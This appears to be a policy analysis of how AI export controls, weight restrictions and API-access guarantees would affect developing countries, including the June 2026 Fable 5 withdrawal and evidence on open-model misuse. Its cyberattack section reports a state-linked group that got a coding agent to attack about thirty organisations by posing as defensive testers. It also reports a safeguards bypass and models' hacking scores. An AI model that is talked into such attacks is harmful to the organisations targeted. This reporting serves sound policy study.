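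| Criterion | Released Chinese models that meet it | Could it catch a model like Qwen3.6-27B, the base of SEA-LION v4.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | None known | No: it would need over 600 trillion training tokens |
| 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8 Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | No: it has about 1/74 as many |
| Global top ten | Depends on the ranking; candidates include GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Possibly, if it ranked highly for use or training efficiency |

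Usage rankings are the most worrying criterion for developing countries. A cheap model is likely to rank highly because many people can afford to run it, even if it is much weaker than the frontier models. When Colville wrote, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. An authority concerned only with dangerous abilities would have no reason to copy this criterion.

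SEA-LION, Latam-GPT and N-ATLaS could all stay in use under the draft. Thresholds like these would affect developing countries, if at all, through the next generations of models.

### If the best teachers stay private

AI Singapore distilled SEA-LION v4.5 from Qwen3.5-397B, a model almost fifteen times its size. The compute formula, applied to the smaller model, does not count the compute Alibaba used to train the larger one. A distilled model can therefore stay far below a compute threshold even if the larger model is well above it. This helps developing countries only as long as someone lets them use the larger model.

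Qwen3.5-397B has about a fifth of the parameters that would trigger China's size criterion, so AI Singapore could probably repeat the exercise under the draft. Its successors may meet the criterion. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. If Alibaba could not publish them, AI Singapore would have to use an older teacher or query a new one through an API, which would usually withhold most of the token probabilities that distillation relies on.

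Alibaba could also distil the large model itself and publish the small one. Most users would then lose little, and those who lost most would mainly be speakers of languages that Alibaba had no commercial reason to include. It is not entirely clear whether Chinese companies could hand over such models without a licence, because the ministry has not defined the "lightweight" versions that are exempt. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on the label alone, since a compressed or distilled model may raise different issues from a full base model.

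An international authority might go further and restrict small models distilled from ones it had refused to release. It would have a safety reason to do so if the small models had picked up the dangerous abilities. Such a rule would directly restrict models of SEA-LION's size, which the compute and size thresholds alone would not.

### Fixed thresholds in a changing field

A fixed compute threshold would not cover the same kinds of models for long. As developers use more compute for training, ordinary models get closer to the threshold. Meanwhile, better data and methods let developers achieve the same results with less compute, so new models below the threshold can do what only models above it could do before.

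Araujo's tests of Latam-GPT give a rough idea of how fast small models catch up with larger ones. On academic subjects, Gemma 4 31B easily beat Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than twice its size and about two years older. A smaller model therefore caught up in less than two years on this test, perhaps much less. This is only one comparison, and developers may have prepared the newer model better for this kind of question. The scores also don't directly measure training compute, because a developer can train a small model on far more text.

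To keep restricting models with a given level of ability, an authority would have to lower its compute threshold as training methods improved. If the compute needed to reach that level halved four times, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 6.25 × 10²⁴, just below the estimate for Llama 3.1 70B, the base model for Latam-GPT. A new model trained with no more compute than Llama 3.1 70B could then need approval.

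Not every government would lower its threshold. China's commerce ministry says it will remove outdated technologies from the catalogue as the field advances, according to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). This makes sense if the purpose is to protect valuable know-how, which is how ChinaTalk mainly interprets the draft's controls on frontier models. Know-how is less worth protecting once competitors have something better. A safety authority has less reason to relax its limits, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models appear. Defences might improve enough to make that ability less dangerous, but the authority would need evidence of this before raising its threshold.

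A promise that today's models will stay available would therefore not protect developing countries from a later reduction in the threshold for new ones.

### Thresholds that follow the frontier

Under a top-ten rule, the controls stop applying to a model once ten newer models overtake it, and its developer can then publish it. A ministry that wanted the model would have to wait, and how long would depend on how quickly other companies released better ones.

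Open-weight models already lag the most capable models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to the British estimate that Hedlin cites. If an authority then held each release back for six months, ministries would get models ten to thirteen months behind. A former White House AI official quoted by UDN estimated the American lead over China at perhaps six to nine months, but that estimate doesn't measure the open-weight lag, because it compares countries and some Chinese models are closed.

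For many tasks, such a delay would be tolerable. An assistant for nurses that already works well remains useful even when a better model exists. A delay would do more harm where existing models are still poor, as N-ATLaS is in Yoruba. Speakers of such languages might wait longest for their first useful model.

A relative threshold is also a poor measure of danger. In a year of rapid progress, the eleventh-ranked model might be capable of serious harm and still go unrestricted. If progress stalled, officials would go on restricting the top ten even after their abilities had become common. The rule appeals because it is predictable for developing countries, which would know that restrictions on any one model would eventually lapse. China's version is less predictable because its long list of possible rankings makes it hard to tell when a model has left the top ten on all of them.

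### Whether companies would keep publishing

The supply of open weights depends on a few companies that give away expensive products. According to a study by MIT and Hugging Face, reported in China Review News' *中國大模型正躋身全球第一梯隊* (2025), Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of global downloads of open models over a year and American developers for 15.8%. Chinese companies have given up revenue to win trust and users abroad through open releases. If a company could no longer publish its flagship, it would lose some of the reputation that open releases bring. It might then have less reason to publish smaller models, or it might publish more of them to stay known, but nobody has tested which would happen.

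Future Chinese models may not all be available abroad. In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing three people with knowledge of the talks, that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered closed models and some open-weight ones, according to World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*, and the limits might have applied only to future releases. One option was to keep the most capable future models inside China. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but advised readers to stop taking every future release for granted.

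The October draft is milder than that option. It includes easier terms for open releases, and the ministry promises extra help with exports for capacity building among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated. DeepSeek released new open software four days after the announcement. In ChinaTalk's view, the exemption for published technology gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final. A burst of releases now would give developing countries more models to use for a while, but it would not show that companies intended to keep releasing them.

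Controls on large models could also affect people who never use one, by restricting software such as DeepSeek's DeepInfer, which makes models run more efficiently and is especially valuable where chips are scarce. Colville argues that DeepInfer might need a licence under the final rules, because the draft covers technology for speeding up models in the top ten and DeepInfer supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If later versions of DeepInfer became unavailable, a ministry could have all the model weights it wanted and still pay more to run them.

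If China alone restricted its open models, other suppliers might fill the gap, as long as their models covered the languages a country needed. Shivam mentions that Nvidia and other companies are working with developers to expand access to open models, and Google's Gemma did better than Alibaba's Qwen in Araujo's Spanish tests. An agreement that bound both China and the United States would remove most of these alternatives among the most capable models, and the incentive to publish smaller models could weaken in both countries at once.

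### Could tests of capability spare harmless models?

Supporters of restrictions can answer many of these objections by proposing to measure capability directly. An authority would refuse a release only if tests showed that the model gave real help with, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would ignore the model's popularity and could approve a very large model if it proved harmless. It would be unlikely to refuse a Yoruba assistant that struggles to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

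China's draft already contains rules of this kind. It would ban exports of AI that can generate and disguise malicious code if its performance exceeds specified levels, and require licences for systems that meet set benchmarks for finding software vulnerabilities. A body concerned only with safety could keep rules like these and drop the ones on size and ranking.

Such tests would be harder to apply to general-purpose models. A model that can find a hole in a hospital's software can help an attacker break in or help the hospital's engineers repair it. A poor country with few security specialists might value this ability highly, but a capability threshold could deny it the model because the model has that ability. The authority would have to weigh the benefit to defenders against the danger from attackers, and it could not do so from a test score alone.

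Somebody would also have to test each model to show that it was harmless. Testing would add modestly to the cost of a release for OpenAI or Alibaba, but it could be a heavy expense for a project with Latam-GPT's budget. A sensible authority would exempt models below some amount of compute, and perhaps also adapted versions of approved models. That would bring back a compute threshold, though only to decide which models to test, and people could still avoid it by fine-tuning a small model for harm.

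Even a well-designed capability threshold would eventually protect small models less, because efficiency gains make them more capable. If a model of 30 billion parameters can match the general abilities of one more than twice its size within two years, it may in time match the dangerous abilities of today's largest models too. The threshold would then apply to it despite its size, and a ministry that had relied on small models to avoid the rules would need the same permission as everyone else.

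## Could guaranteed API access replace open weights?

If an authority refused to let a developer publish a model's weights, people abroad could still use the model through an API, as China's draft rules would allow for Chinese models. Supporters of restrictions could go further and offer developing countries guaranteed API access if they accept limits on weights. No producer state is known to have made that offer, so its terms can only be inferred. The most useful evidence comes from June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide within hours.

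### What each route does better

| Need | API access | Weights on local servers |
|---|---|---|
| Language adaptation | Only if the company offers fine-tuning; the adapted version stays on its servers | Any kind of further training, given engineers and hardware |
| Data kept in the country | Only if the company runs servers there | Yes |
| Offline use | No | Yes, for models small enough for local machines |
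| Continuity | Until the company or its government ends the service | As long as the hardware works |
| Inspection | Tests of the model's answers | Tests of its answers and its internal workings |
| Price | Lower for light or irregular use | Lower for heavy, steady use |
| Top capability | The best models on sale | Usually some months behind |

The API's biggest advantage is capability, because most states cannot host the largest open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that the Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running its open-weight model Kimi K3. They estimate that domestic infrastructure to run models for government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. An API requires almost no upfront spending, and the provider maintains the model.

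A country that could afford to run Kimi K3 would still get a weaker model than the best closed ones for some kinds of work. In July 2026 British and American government testers measured its ability to carry out cyberattacks, which defenders also need to find flaws in their own systems. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the testers gave the models 41 recent flaws in a browser component. The most capable closed models ran code of their choosing with about 20 of them on average, and Kimi K3 with none. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the testers did.

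Whether open weights or API access is better for adapting a model to a language depends on the language and the method. N-ATLaS's developers fine-tuned Llama on questions and answers, which a closed model's fine-tuning service could in principle have accepted. Latam-GPT's developers continued pre-training on 300 billion tokens, a service companies do not usually sell through an API. But a ministry may not need fine-tuning or further pre-training if the closed model already works well in its language. The model specialised in Chilean Spanish, for example, did not outperform one of OpenAI's smaller closed models.

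Local weights are better for sensitive data. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it kept data from customers' use of its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A health ministry using Fable 5 would have had to let the company store any patient details in nurses' questions. A contract could forbid this or require the data to stay on servers in the country, but an API would still not work in a clinic without an internet connection.

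### When local servers become cheaper

A ministry pays for a server whether or not anyone uses it, but it pays for an API by the token. Local use becomes cheaper above this volume:

break-even tokens per month = monthly cost of the server ÷ API price per token

Suppose a server costs $6,000 a month and an API charges $0.50 per million tokens (round figures for illustration, not market quotes). The two cost the same at 12 billion tokens a month ($6,000 ÷ $0.50 per million). If a nurse's question and its answer take 2,000 tokens together, a health ministry would need 6 million exchanges a month to break even, which is 50,000 nurses each asking four questions every day. At a tenth of that traffic, its own server would cost $5 per million tokens, ten times the API price.

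The real break-even is probably higher. Twelve billion tokens a month averages about 4,600 a second. If the nurses asked all their questions within the same eight hours each day, the server would have to process nearly 14,000 tokens a second during those hours. If that took two servers, the break-even would double to 24 billion tokens a month, and the API would again be cheaper for this ministry. Engineers' salaries would raise the break-even further.

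One server would pay for itself at 1.2 billion tokens a month compared with an API that charged $5 per million tokens. But an API at that price would probably offer a better model than the one on the ministry's server. The cheapest APIs often serve open-weight models, so restrictions on new open weights could both raise API prices and remove the ministry's local alternative.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

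On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for the government to test AI models before release. The order did not authorise compulsory licences, according to Compliance Week. A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 had safeguards for general users, and Anthropic had lifted some of these in Mythos 5 for a limited group.

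In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before the company gave either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He did not explain why. Anthropic understood that someone had told the government of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

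The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including foreign staff at Anthropic. The company disabled both models for everyone because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models kept working. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including India, had been using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in energy, water, health and telecommunications systems.

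On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers at the government's request.

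Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. According to RANE (2026), the restored version switched to the older Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging.

#### How governments reacted

The G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, met in France the week after the 12 June order, while both models were still unavailable. President Macron called the American move "strictly nationalist", according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), and promised more money for France's own AI industry. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, attended as a guest. Clubic reports that he wanted democracies to have unrestricted access to advanced models to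 protect critical infrastructure. That principle would help India, but not the many developing countries that Washington does not regard as democracies.

Delegations also discussed a "trusted partner" status for countries and companies. National authorities would check in advance whether an organisation posed a security risk, according to Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA*. The summit ended without agreement on this status.

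*US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports that a senior official said India would seek renewed access through diplomacy. The government then asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy, and planned more domestic data centres, according to *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar).

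Indian business leaders drew different conclusions. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, urged organisations to try smaller models, including domestic and open-source ones. Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models* reports that others, such as Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, have argued that India should concentrate on applications. Pankit Desai, head of the Indian security company Sequretek, told Das and Aryan that losing Fable 5 would hardly matter but that losing Mythos 5 was a setback. India has its own model developers, and some of its agencies had early access to Mythos, so its reaction is a poor guide to opinion in countries that have neither.

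The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* was among the analyses that predicted the episode would push customers towards Chinese models. It is hard to tell from the market data whether this happened. According to Dawn, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of use on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, but the order came only in mid-June, and open models were already attracting customers with lower prices.

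### What a company's promise is worth

Even if Anthropic had signed a contract promising a health ministry uninterrupted access to Fable 5, the company would still have had to obey Lutnick's letter. Buying the model through a large cloud provider would not have helped either. Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers of those platforms lost access at the same time. The ministry might have claimed damages, but most suppliers' contracts excuse suppliers when the law forbids them to provide the service.

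The loss was also narrower than some reactions imply. It lasted 18 days and affected two models that were three days old. A nurses' assistant built on an older Anthropic model would have worked throughout. Allowing open weights would not have given the ministry Fable 5 either, because Anthropic had never published that model's weights. Organisations defending computer networks had the most to lose, because they may need the newest model to protect against attackers who may soon have something similar.

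The legal precedent matters more than the length of the interruption. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the United States had previously applied export controls to chips but never to an AI model. The government acted without published criteria or notice. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the case may prove an aberration but expect governments to use the power again now that it has worked.

A second withdrawal might cut off only foreigners. In June, American customers lost the models along with everyone else, which gave Washington a strong reason to settle quickly. If companies learn to verify nationality, the government could let Americans keep their access, and it would be under less pressure at home to restore access for foreigners.

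### What a credible guarantee would contain

A credible guarantee would have to bind the producer state as well as the company. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies, as they do when negotiating energy or defence supplies. Those terms would not be enough for a guarantee meant to replace open weights.

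The guarantee would also have to hold up in a security emergency. Someone might find an easy way to make the model plan attacks on hospitals, or the producer state might call a dispute with the customer's government a matter of national security. A good guarantee would let the producer state switch off a dangerous model but stop it from using access as leverage in a dispute. The table applies that test to seven possible terms.

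| Term | What it would provide | In a security emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty obligation | The producer state may order a withdrawal only on published grounds | The state could still suspend access, but the treaty could limit the scope and duration |
| Notice period | For example, twelve months' warning before a version ends | Impossible for a dangerous model; possible for the version before it |
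| Regional hosting | Servers in or near the country, under local data law | Little help if the operator must obey the producer state |
| Fine-tuning rights | Permission to adapt the model and keep all training data and tests | The adapted version stops with its base; the ministry can reuse the data on another model |
| Price terms | A maximum price and reserved capacity | Would hold unless the producer state rationed computing power |
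| Weights in escrow | A neutral body keeps a copy and releases it on agreed conditions | Unsafe for a dangerous model; workable for an older, tested one |
| Remedy | A replacement service and compensation | Would hold, since the state could pay without restoring the model |

The treaty's exceptions would be the hardest part to negotiate, because states rarely give up the right to protect their security. The main treaty on trade in goods, for example, lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security in an international emergency. An access treaty would almost certainly contain a similar exception, though its drafters could require a producer state suspending access to name the model and the danger. They could also make the suspension lapse after, say, 30 days unless an independent panel extended it.

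They could also require equal treatment, so that a producer state could withdraw a model from foreigners only if it also withdrew it from its own citizens. Lutnick's order would have broken that rule. Washington would have a serious objection, since it can prosecute an American who misuses a model much more easily than it can prosecute a foreign intelligence officer. A compromise might allow restrictions on named users or on countries under an arms embargo, while protecting access for a health ministry that had already passed a check.

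Eligibility could become a problem, because if access depends on trusted-partner status, the producer state can ask for something in return. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. A poorer country with less to offer might have to accept stricter terms, or might not be invited.

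The most realistic way to handle emergencies may be to guarantee a level of service rather than a particular model. The producer state could switch off the newest version at once, as long as the company kept an older one running at the same price. Anthropic did roughly this in June by leaving its other models online, though nothing obliged it to. An older model would usually be enough for a nurses' assistant, but it might not be for a team defending a power grid against attackers with the newest tools.

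Compensation would discourage false emergencies. A producer state would think harder before cutting off a country for political reasons if it had to pay for moving every affected service to another supplier. The promise to pay would be more credible if the state deposited the money in advance with a bank outside its control. Even then, a rich state might decide the leverage was worth the payment.

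#### How weight escrow could work

Buyers of business software sometimes have a neutral company hold the source code in escrow and release it to them if the supplier goes bankrupt or abandons the product. An AI developer could likewise deposit an encrypted copy of a model's weights with an escrow body, which would run the model on secure servers to check that its answers matched those of the commercial service. The escrow body could divide the decryption key among five institutions in different countries, so that any three together could unlock the weights but no single government could.

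The agreement would list the events that trigger a release, such as the developer's collapse, a breach of the price terms, or a withdrawal the panel ruled unjustified. Eligible governments could then run the model themselves or through an approved host. Unlike publication, this would give the weights to only a few parties, and the hosts could watch for misuse.

Escrow would still be less dependable than a copy the ministry already had. The producer state would first have to let the weights leave its control. The Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control in January 2025. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that the underlying legal powers remain. Every escrow site would also be a target for thieves. The beneficiaries would need servers on standby, since a country that had relied entirely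 on an API might have nowhere to run the model.

An escrow limited to models about a year old would reduce these difficulties. Testers would know more about the models' dangers, and a thief would gain less by stealing them. The copy would be somewhat dated, given how quickly newer models have overtaken older ones in Spanish, but a public service could keep running on it while the government looked for another supplier.

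### Lessons from uranium and satellite navigation

States have built a supply guarantee for another sensitive technology. The IAEA owns a bank of low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for nuclear power stations, at a plant in Kazakhstan. The bank received its first uranium in 2019 and holds about 90 tonnes, enough to load one large reactor. Donors including the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and a private American foundation contributed about $150 million.

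A state can buy from the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank if its supply has been disrupted and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. It must pay the market price and have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which lets inspectors check that it is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. These conditions were set in advance, and the IAEA already owns the fuel, so a supplier that cuts off a customer has no vote on that customer's request. This is a much stronger guarantee than a promise of future deliveries, but it is untested, since no state is known to have drawn on the bank.

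Weights in escrow could have the same ownership and fixed conditions, but they differ from uranium in three ways. A model soon falls behind newer ones, while uranium fuel stays useful for decades. A state that receives weights can copy them without limit, whereas it uses up the fuel it receives. A dangerous model may also be ready to use, while low-enriched uranium needs much more processing before anyone can make a bomb with it.

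While states were negotiating the fuel bank, some developing countries feared that it would become an excuse to deny them enrichment technology. The IAEA answered that states could use the bank without giving up any right to develop their own fuel production. Under a bargain that offered API access in place of open weights, developing countries would have to make the kind of concession that the fuel bank did not require.

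Satellite navigation shows that countries may build their own systems when their access depends only on a promise. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of losing service was enough to make even allies build alternatives. Europe funded Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. India built a regional system, NavIC.

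Distrust was only one motive. Europe also wanted a space industry, and China wanted its own military system. The comparison is still discouraging for an API guarantee, because close allies with long experience of American commitments spent heavily to avoid relying on them. Most developing countries could not afford to build their own systems, but they benefited anyway, because ordinary phones can now use several systems at once and no single government can easily deprive them of navigation. The equivalent in AI would be a service that could switch between American and Chinese models, which would protect a ministry unless both governments restricted access at the same time.

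### The dependence that open weights leave in place

Defenders of an API guarantee can reply that open weights do not make a country independent either, since it still needs foreign chips and someone to release the next model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. The rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have capped most countries' imports of computing power.

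A country that downloads weights still depends on foreign suppliers for chips and new models, so it does not have full sovereignty, but losing those suppliers would affect it more slowly than losing access to an API. If the United States stops selling chips to a country, the servers it already owns keep running until they wear out. If Alibaba stops publishing models, SEA-LION keeps working and gradually falls behind. If a government orders an API closed, the service can stop the same day. A ministry with its own copy of the weights would have months or years to negotiate, find another supplier or save for new equipment.

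That advantage disappears if the ministry rents foreign servers to run its open-weight model, because the host's government can order the host to stop. An open model's usual download site may also become unavailable. In July 2026, amid reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, American technology companies published statements defending access to open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store the weights themselves and keep enough hardware to run them. They also suggest using at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, with an open-weight model as a fallback.

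Many developing countries could afford a modest version of this. A health ministry could use a foreign API for difficult questions and keep a small model on its own machines for routine ones and for when API access is interrupted. It would have to test the switch to the local model regularly, because an untested fallback may fail when nurses need it. Under a strict release authority, the API could keep improving while the fallback became increasingly outdated, unless the authority approved newer small models or allowed the release of older large ones after a fixed time.

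## How exposed are developing countries to misuse of open-weight models?

Developing countries would gain from restrictions that kept dangerous models away from people who attack their hospitals, defraud their citizens or interfere in their elections. Criminals there already use AI, but investigators have rarely established which models, and much of the known harm does not require anything close to a frontier model. The case for limiting frontier releases depends mainly on what attackers could do with future models.

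The fullest recent evidence comes from Africa. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) combines data from security companies with a survey that 36 of INTERPOL's 49 African member countries answered. In a press release about the report, INTERPOL (2026) claimed that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa, but this probably misreads the survey. The report splits the figure into 47% "occasionally" and 8% "frequently", which look like countries' answers to a question about how often they see AI in their cases. Those percentages match 17 and 3 of the 36 countries. If that reading is right, about 20 countries see criminals using AI at least occasionally, and the share of crimes that involve AI is unknown.

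### Cyberattacks

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attacker demands money to unlock them. In August 2025, a ransomware attack stopped Nigeria's customs service from clearing cargo at the country's major ports, causing an estimated $18 million in storage fees. The same month, suspected ransomware compromised the systems that monitor Uganda's power grid. INTERPOL describes the ransomware of two criminal groups, Qilin and Akira, as AI-driven, but does not explain how the groups used AI or which model they used.

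INTERPOL also describes PromptLock, ransomware that uses a language model to write its malicious code. ESET, the security company that found it, identified the model as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. PromptLock turned out to be an academic prototype, and INTERPOL has not seen criminals use anything like it at scale. With about 20 billion parameters, gpt-oss-20b is smaller than the base model of SEA-LION v4.5, so a limit on frontier releases would almost certainly not have covered it.

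The best-documented real attack by an AI system involved a closed model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and linked the group to the Chinese state. The group got the model to cooperate by claiming to be doing defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also produced some false results, so the attackers had to check its work. Anthropic could not have seen the misuse if the group had been running downloaded weights.

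#### What Kimi K3 could do

The best public test of a large open-weight model's hacking ability is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published it on 23 July 2026, days before Moonshot AI planned to release Kimi K3's weights.

ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon University test with the 41 browser flaws, also gives credit for partial progress towards taking control. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. The simulated company network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a complete attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

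| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws used to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

UK AISI and CAISI conclude from a simulation that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access. Many public offices in poor countries probably have such networks. But the simulation had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and included a deliberately built attack route. The results are preliminary, and the agencies based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

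The table also overstates what an ordinary criminal would get from the American models, which the testers ran without their system-level safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. The agencies first reported this before the planned release of the weights, so Moonshot's own service might also have helped an attacker. Keeping weights private does not prevent misuse if the developer offers the same abilities through an API without effective controls. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, but a licence will not deter someone already planning a crime.

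#### How quickly open models catch up

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. It was published before AISI had run the same tests on Kimi K3. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from what a data analyst could do to what needs deep expertise. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

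In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. If open-weight models stayed as far behind closed models as before, they would match these two between August and November. AISI warns that its results cannot predict whether this will happen. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it did not try to draw out their full ability.

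AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but that time is much less useful to a government that has no one to do the work.

### Why the same attack does more harm where defenders are few

In April 2022 the criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and knocked out its tax and customs systems. The government refused to pay, and in May the new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency. Weeks later a different group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, and staff had to go back to paper records. Costa Rica had to seek help from abroad, including from the United States and Spain. In a small state, a single customs platform or set of health records may serve the whole country, so one break-in can disrupt imports or medical appointments nationwide.

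These attacks happened months before ChatGPT's release, so they show how vulnerable a state can be but are not evidence about AI. Conti is still relevant because a shortage of skilled labour seems to have limited what it could do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites research on the group's internal operations, which found that it advertised jobs with demanding requirements. With more staff, it could plausibly have attacked more victims.

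Murphy and Stone call organisations with old software, few security staff and slow updates "trailing-edge organisations". In their view, most of these have escaped serious attacks because attackers had better things to do with their time. A profit-seeking attacker goes ahead only if:

chance of success × payoff > cost of the attempt + expected cost of punishment

Suppose a small clinic could pay a ransom of $300 and one attempt in ten succeeds. An attacker would then make an average of $30 per attempt, far too little to be worth a skilled human's time. AISI estimates that a full-length run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Only DeepSeek V4-Pro would make attacking the clinic profitable. It didn't get as far as the other two models and might not succeed one time in ten, but a slightly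 better model at the same price could.

AI may also change the other terms. Murphy and Stone expect it to let unskilled people launch attacks, and to remove the habits and reused code that help investigators identify attackers. They also expect attackers to turn public descriptions of software flaws into working attacks much faster, which would leave less time to install updates.

Their argument is about companies, many of them in rich countries. Extending it to states is an inference, but one that fits much of what African police forces report. In the INTERPOL survey, 94% of agencies had insufficient tools for examining digital evidence, and only 17% of countries had a cybercrime unit with more than 100 staff. Many units had fewer than ten. A year earlier, 90% of African countries said they needed to significantly improve their law enforcement or prosecution capacity (INTERPOL, 2025). Where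 police rarely catch anyone, offenders can expect almost no punishment.

Readiness varies widely among developing countries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, put 46 countries in the top tier of its 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Rwanda. The index rates laws, institutions and training rather than success in stopping attacks, so a country can score well and still suffer badly. African police have had some successes, including an INTERPOL operation in Ghana that recovered 30 terabytes of data encrypted by ransomware, but INTERPOL calls such results exceptional.

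Some computers go without security updates for months, even though a lag of four to seven months should be long enough to install them. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 spread through computers that lacked a Windows fix Microsoft had released two months earlier. Equifax, a large American credit agency with its own security staff, left one system without a critical fix for almost five months, and attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans. In 2025 the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, found more than 6,000 exploitable vulnerabilities across Africa, which INTERPOL describes as well documented, publicly known and easy to exploit. Attackers do not need a frontier model to exploit these vulnerabilities, and withholding such a model would not fix them.

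### Fraud

Fraud affects far more people than any other harm considered here. In the survey, 97% of countries reported mobile money fraud. In Kenya, criminals used more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards to take over customers' phone numbers and stole an estimated $3.8 million from their mobile wallets, or about $31 per card. When thefts are this small, criminals' earnings depend more on the number of victims than on the skill of each attempt, which makes automation attractive.

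INTERPOL documents several uses of AI in fraud. A deepfake video of a prominent Ugandan promoted a fake investment scheme that took more than $2 million before the authorities intervened. Criminals also use AI to write emails that imitate a company's executives and to invent identities that can pass a bank's checks. INTERPOL does not say whether any of these cases involved an open-weight model.

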